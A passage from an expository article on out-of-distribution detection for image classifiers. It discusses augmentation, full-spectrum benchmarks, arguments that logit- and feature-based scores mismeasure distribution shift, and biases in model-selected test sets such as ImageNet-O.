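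Data augmentation helps some detectors more than others. Training the network with AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored average for the predicted class, from 61.2% to 69.7% in the full-spectrum test. MSP gained only 2.4 points. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains the network on outliers, improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes but reduced its accuracy on shifted images by over 10%.

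Whether the full-spectrum scores understate performance depends on what the detector is for. The ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of the ordinary images correctly but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum ID set, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images. If a detector accepted all the shifted images, roughly two-thirds of the classifier's answers on them would be wrong. Flagging these images is a false alarm for someone who wants to discover new classes, but many of the flags are useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers. The full-spectrum AUROC counts them all as errors.

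### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues, who also showed that more training data can make Bayesian detection worse, object to the whole approach of detecting OOD inputs from a classifier's logits or features, not only to particular benchmarks. An OOD detector is supposed to tell whether an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and scores based on features measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. These measures often agree with whether the input comes from a different distribution, but they don't have to.

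Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so it is reasonable for a classifier to be uncertain about them even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data, logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only around 60% against ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes were carefully selected. A network can also be confident on OOD images. On the "striped" images in Textures, it was as confident as on ID images, and detection was close to chance. Some of those images contain zebras, which are an ID class, so contamination may be partly responsible.

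Li and colleagues show the problem with features in a small near-OOD example. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to 95% test accuracy, then used dogs as OOD data. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. In Long and colleagues' terms, most of the difference between cats and dogs lies outside this network's semantic difference space.

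Adding a class for "anything else" doesn't solve the problem in general. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

One reply is that the three-class network is an extreme case. Because only one of its classes is an animal, it can classify well with almost any representation of animals. In the experiment with dog breeds, finer labels raised MSP's score on the same new breeds from 51% to 74%. Fort and colleagues' pretrained network separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 96%, even though it used a feature distance, which Li and colleagues consider the wrong thing to measure. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection,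 but point out that it doesn't remove the errors. Even with a very large DINOv2 network, a linear classifier trained on both ID and ImageNet-OOD features had an error (one minus the AUROC) of over 5%.

The error they call irreducible is a limit for linear classifiers on one layer of one network, and a better network could lower it. Their evidence about which features matter is harder to dispute. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with a small Vision Transformer, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The directions a detector will need aren't known in advance, so it is also unclear how much of the gap between the probe and the detectors on SSB-hard can be closed.

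Modelling the ID data directly doesn't avoid the objection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID),

and a model of the ID data supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 92%, the best possible.

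However, the same example also gives a reason to use the perfect model. If the OOD data had a mean of −2 instead, the perfect model's AUROC would still be 86%, while the wrong model's would drop to 8%. A score based on the ID data alone is seldom the best for any particular OOD dataset, but it can be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which OOD data will arrive. Li and colleagues do establish that no such score is guaranteed to work. A high AUROC on one near pair is evidence of how well a score will do on similar pairs, but not much evidence of whether it will detect a class that the network's features can't distinguish from a known one.

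### Test sets chosen with a model

Researchers sometimes make a benchmark hard by using a model to choose the images. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. It includes only images that a ResNet-50, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, classified confidently, so MSP on that network was bound to do badly.

Choosing images that one detector misses can make two equally good detectors look very different. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 30 of 100 OOD images, and 18 of these are the same. On a benchmark made from A's 30 misses, A misses 100% of the images and B misses 60%. B looks far better only because the researchers used A to choose the images. Such a benchmark puts detectors that closely resemble A at a disadvantage, because they share more of its mistakes, and favors those that use different information or a different architecture. This kind of difficulty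 may also not last. EVA02-L's best miss rate on ImageNet-O was 18.0%, slightly lower than on Textures, a far dataset.

Selecting images that the network classifies confidently can also increase the share contaminated with ID objects. If 5% of the candidate images contain an ID object, and the network is confident about 90% of those and 10% of the rest, then 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, of the selected images are contaminated. The actual rate in ImageNet-O is 20.2%, lower than in SSB-hard and IN1k-OOD, which also come from ImageNet-21K. Some filtering during ImageNet-O's construction presumably removed many contaminated images, though *In or Out?* judges it insufficient.

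The direction of the bias depends on how the images are selected. Choosing images that a classifier labels with high confidence biases the benchmark against MSP. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues instead kept generated images on which an ensemble disagreed, which favours scores based on disagreement. OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet reflects the results of many detectors, so it is less likely to put any one of them at a disadvantage, but it still favours new methods that fail on different images from the old ones. Fi-ImageNet-1k starts from human labelling mistakes rather than any detector's scores, although networks trained on similar mistakes may share them.
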